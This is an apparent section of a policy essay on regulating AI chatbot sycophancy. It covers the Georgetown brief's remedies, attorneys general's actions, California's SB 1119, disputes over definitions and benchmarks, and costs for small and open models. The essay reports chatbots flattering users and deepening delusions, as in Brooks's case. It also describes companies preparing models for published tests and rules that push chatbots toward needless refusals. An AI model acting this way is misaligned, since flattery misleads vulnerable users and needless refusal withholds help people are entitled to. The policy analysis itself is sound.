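If one willing company is enough to supply validation, a remedy has to bind every company or change what each earns by supplying it. In November 2025, three former officials of US consumer agencies, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, listed 17 such measures in a Georgetown Law brief, *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* They doubt that companies will adopt the measures voluntarily, because many could reduce revenue. They also distrust companies' own reporting. They objected that OpenAI, in its newly published figures on users in distress, had chosen its own categories and warned that later figures might not be comparable.

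### Recalls and release decisions

The brief's first proposal would require a company that can't stem dangerous sycophancy to withdraw its chatbot entirely. Suppose a more flattering update would earn an extra $10 million before anyone could force its withdrawal, and a recall would cost $100 million. A 5% chance of a recall has an expected cost of $5 million, so the update would still be profitable, but a 20% chance raises the expected cost to $20 million and makes the update a loss. The deterrent depends on how likely a regulator is to detect the problem.

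The regulator would also need a threshold for ordering a recall. Georgetown Law's brief doesn't propose one, but it suggests asking companies what number or severity of incidents led to past recalls and how long the companies took to act.

A company can quickly recall a chatbot that runs on its own servers. OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o update with the earlier version in about a day. But Allan Brooks's spiral into false beliefs began after that earlier version had returned, so a regulator would have to test the replacement too.

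The brief also recommends separating safety decisions from revenue. If a separate safety team could block a release such as the GPT-4o update, the product team would have to convince people whose jobs don't depend on growth. Nguyen, Meyer and Levine suggest asking how often safety reviews override commercial priorities, but a count of zero could mean either that nobody proposes risky features any more or that the safety team has no power. A regulator would learn more from records of individual disputes, especially if they name who approved each release.

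### Executive pay

The brief proposes that executive pay should not reward sycophantic design that retains users at the expense of safety. It also proposes making safety count in performance reviews, which is harder to do well.

Suppose an executive gets $1 million if daily users grow by 5%, and a flattering design raises the chance of that from 40% to 60%. The design then adds an average of $200,000 to her pay. If she also loses $500,000 whenever an audit finds too much sycophancy, and the design raises that risk from 10% to 60%, it costs her an average of $250,000 and she is better off rejecting it. But if the audit misses much of the problem, so that the risk rises only to 35%, the average cost falls to $125,000 and she gains $75,000 by choosing the flattering design.

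Taking user growth out of the bonus formula would avoid this difficulty. A regulator could check the change by reading the contract, without measuring sycophancy. Some of the incentive would remain, because executives who own shares still gain when the company grows.

### Independent audits

Nguyen, Meyer and Levine would prefer that government agencies conduct audits, and want agencies to at least be able to review them. They also want companies to check whether their training data rewards flattery, and to publish research on whether long sessions and memory make sycophancy worse. Audits make problems harder to hide, provided auditors can see real conversations as well as the model.

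Auditors would need to sample many conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 becomes a delusional spiral, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. An auditor would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Sampling more heavily from long conversations would help, and wouldn't concentrate checks on answers that users disliked.

An auditor chosen and paid by the company may lose a client by reporting bad news. Government auditors face other pressures. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports concerns about the independence of the Commerce Department's AI centre after its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

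### Incident logs and notices to users

The brief proposes public logs of incidents and corrections, with target response times such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs. Bad publicity from each logged incident would hurt the company, but a company can log only the incidents it finds. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 harmful conversations, and one detects 60% of them while the other detects 5%. The first would log 600 incidents and the second 50, so the more careful company would look 12 times worse. A regulator would need an independent estimate of how many incidents each company misses.

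Fines could make honest logging worthwhile. If logging an incident costs a company $1,000 in bad publicity and staff time, and an auditor finds one in 20 unlogged incidents, the fine for each omission found has to exceed $20,000. If the fine applied whether or not the company knew about the incident, the company would also have a reason to look for incidents.

Complaint statistics, which the brief would make public, are a poor substitute because people who enjoy agreement have little reason to complain about it. Users also don't always notice the sycophancy that tests detect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that differences in sycophancy on benchmarks didn't necessarily match how people perceived a chatbot while using it.

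The brief also calls for a "Flo notice" to users exposed to harmful sycophancy, with specific examples. The name comes from the period-tracking app Flo, which had to tell users that it had shared their health data as part of a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Each notice might lead to a cancellation or a lawsuit, which would make it expensive for companies to expose users to sycophancy. Notices would also give users evidence from outside the conversation. A notice quoting ChatGPT's worst replies might have helped Brooks more than the answer he got from OpenAI's support staff, but nobody has tested whether such a notice can weaken a delusion.

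Deciding whom to notify is difficult when spirals are rare. Suppose 700 users in a million are in a spiral, and a classifier flags 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. The company would notify 560 people in a spiral and about 10,000 who aren't. It would also have to scan everyone's private conversations. A regulator would need to know how many affected users received no notice, as well as how many notices were sent.

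### What states and the White House have tried

On 9 December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and makers of companion apps such as Nomi AI, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Several of their 16 requests, including those on recalls, audits, incident logs and notices to users, closely follow the Georgetown brief. The attorneys general also asked companies to tie safety to performance reviews, but left out the brief's separate item on executive pay. They argued that existing laws on defective products, deceptive practices and warnings might apply, and asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*, such letters have no legal force but create a record for later lawsuits.

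On 14 October 2026, eight states, five of which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about the risks. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT operates.

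Only part of this litigation concerns sycophancy. Some of the states also want limits on self-improving AI models until there is evidence that the models share human values. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes a further complaint about hacking. OpenAI could settle those claims without making ChatGPT less agreeable.

OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by saying that it had already built protections for children and wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A settlement with one company can still affect others, because the company that settles does better if its rivals bear the same costs. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, then quickly urged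 its competitors to adopt similar measures.

The White House has taken a voluntary approach. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It is also a general safety plan built around audits and internal controls, so an auditor could test whether a model helps hackers without ever testing whether it encourages a user's delusions.

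California's SB 1119 is binding and covers sycophancy directly, but it protects only minors. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes audits sent to the state's attorney general, public incident reporting and a right for families to sue. *SB 1119* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses the June version of the bill, which set penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. That version kept audit reports confidential, and audits would start only after the attorney general had written rules for them, which could take until January 2028.

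### Deciding what counts as sycophancy

An enforcer has to show that a chatbot broke a rule, and the available definitions make that difficult.

| Definition | What an enforcer would have to show |
| --- | --- |
| Attorneys general's letter: a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval" | What the model is pursuing, which its replies don't directly reveal |
| SB 1119 in June: validation whose main purpose or effect is to optimise engagement, "excessive" if likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices | That the validation serves engagement and is likely to impair the user's choices |
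| A common research test: the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects | That the original answer was correct |

The June wording of SB 1119 could give companies a defence. Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic slightly lowered demand for it, so a company could argue that its extra flattery didn't optimise engagement. The attorneys general define "delusional" outputs too broadly, including anything false or likely to mislead, even a wrong release date for a film. If companies had to log every such mistake, serious cases would be hard to find.

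Experts also often disagree about which behaviours are sycophantic. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem. Open behaviour towards the user as a person, such as unwarranted praise (which scored 1.74) or affirming the user's feelings whether or not that is appropriate, averaged 1.15. Subtler behaviour of this kind, such as leaving out criticism that might hurt, averaged only 0.14. Subtlety made little difference to the ratings for agreement with a user's opinions or claims, where open agreement averaged 1.13 and indirect forms, such as selective evidence, averaged 1.20.

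The disagreement is a bigger problem for a lone auditor than for a panel. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, while the reliability of the average across all 106 experts was 0.96. By the standard formula, averaging three experts' ratings would give a reliability of about 0.40, and averaging 18 would give about 0.80. A regulator could therefore use a large panel to rank behaviours and write its rules from the result, but it would still have to choose where to set the legal limit.

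### Tests that companies can prepare for

Once a regulator relies on a published benchmark, companies have a reason to train for it. A good score on one test may also say little about how a model will do on another. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which checks whether models give in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which covers personal advice. OpenAI reported reducing sycophancy in GPT-5, yet the model still showed a lot of it on ELEPHANT. A company that could choose its own test could probably find one that made its chatbot look good.

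Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual error, and only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities. Regulators who borrowed existing tests would have the same gap in coverage.

Most tests are also too short. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of personal-guidance conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. A test that ends after the first reply would miss any effect of pushback or of a conversation that lasts for weeks. Private tests that change every year and include long conversations would be harder to prepare for, but they would cost more, and companies would find it harder to challenge a result if they couldn't see the questions.

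### Refusals and reasons not to look

Penalties for harmful agreement can make it safer for a company to refuse to talk. Suppose a company earns a third of a cent from a conversation about a painful breakup, and the conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $5,000 penalty. The expected penalty is half a cent, so the company is better off refusing, even if such conversations would help almost everyone who has them.

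California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar worry in 2025 when he vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. AP's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids access to AI chatbots* quotes him as saying that this might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. Because of the veto, nobody could test that prediction. A regulator could reduce the risk by measuring unnecessary refusals alongside sycophancy, much as Anthropic tracks "wet blanket" replies.

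Liability can also discourage research if it depends on what a company knew. A manager who suspects that a chatbot's memory makes delusions worse might not commission a study that could later become evidence in court. The Georgetown brief's demand that companies publish such research could make managers even less willing to commission it, unless the law also requires the research. SB 1119's June version required companies to assess risks to children using data from actual use, which makes it harder for companies to avoid learning about those risks.

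### The companies' case

A court would have to decide whether the chatbot caused the harm, which is often unclear, as in Brooks's case. Companies can also point to benefits for ordinary users, such as people's smaller errors with a standard chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. OpenAI told Levy that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity. These are good reasons not to ban chatbots, but average use can be low even if a few people talk to one for hundreds of hours.

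OpenAI's objection to rules for a single company is stronger. A court order that made only ChatGPT less agreeable could send users who want validation to a rival with weaker safeguards. OpenAI has also supported some regulation. Early in 2026, it joined the advocacy group Common Sense Media in proposing a California ballot measure on chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The two halted the effort after child-safety and other groups criticised both the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature.

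Trade associations told the committee that SB 1119 was too prescriptive, overlapped with SB 243 and would burden startups disproportionately. Per-user costs support the last point, since a $500,000 audit would cost half a cent per user for a chatbot with 100 million users and $10 per user for one with 50,000.

### Small companies and open models

Exempting small companies would lower those costs but could leave out some of the riskiest products, since a small companion app may depend on users' emotional attachment for most of its income. A regulator could instead pay for small companies' audits, or require full audits only of those whose chatbots do badly on a cheaper initial test. The White House accord covers only six companies, all of them large.

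Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are even harder to regulate. Their developer can't recall the copies, read the conversations or notify the users. SB 1119's June version placed its duties on whoever makes a companion chatbot available to people in California, which would include a company that built an app on a downloaded model. But when someone runs the model on a home computer, there is no operator to audit, and the user can instruct the model to agree with everything.
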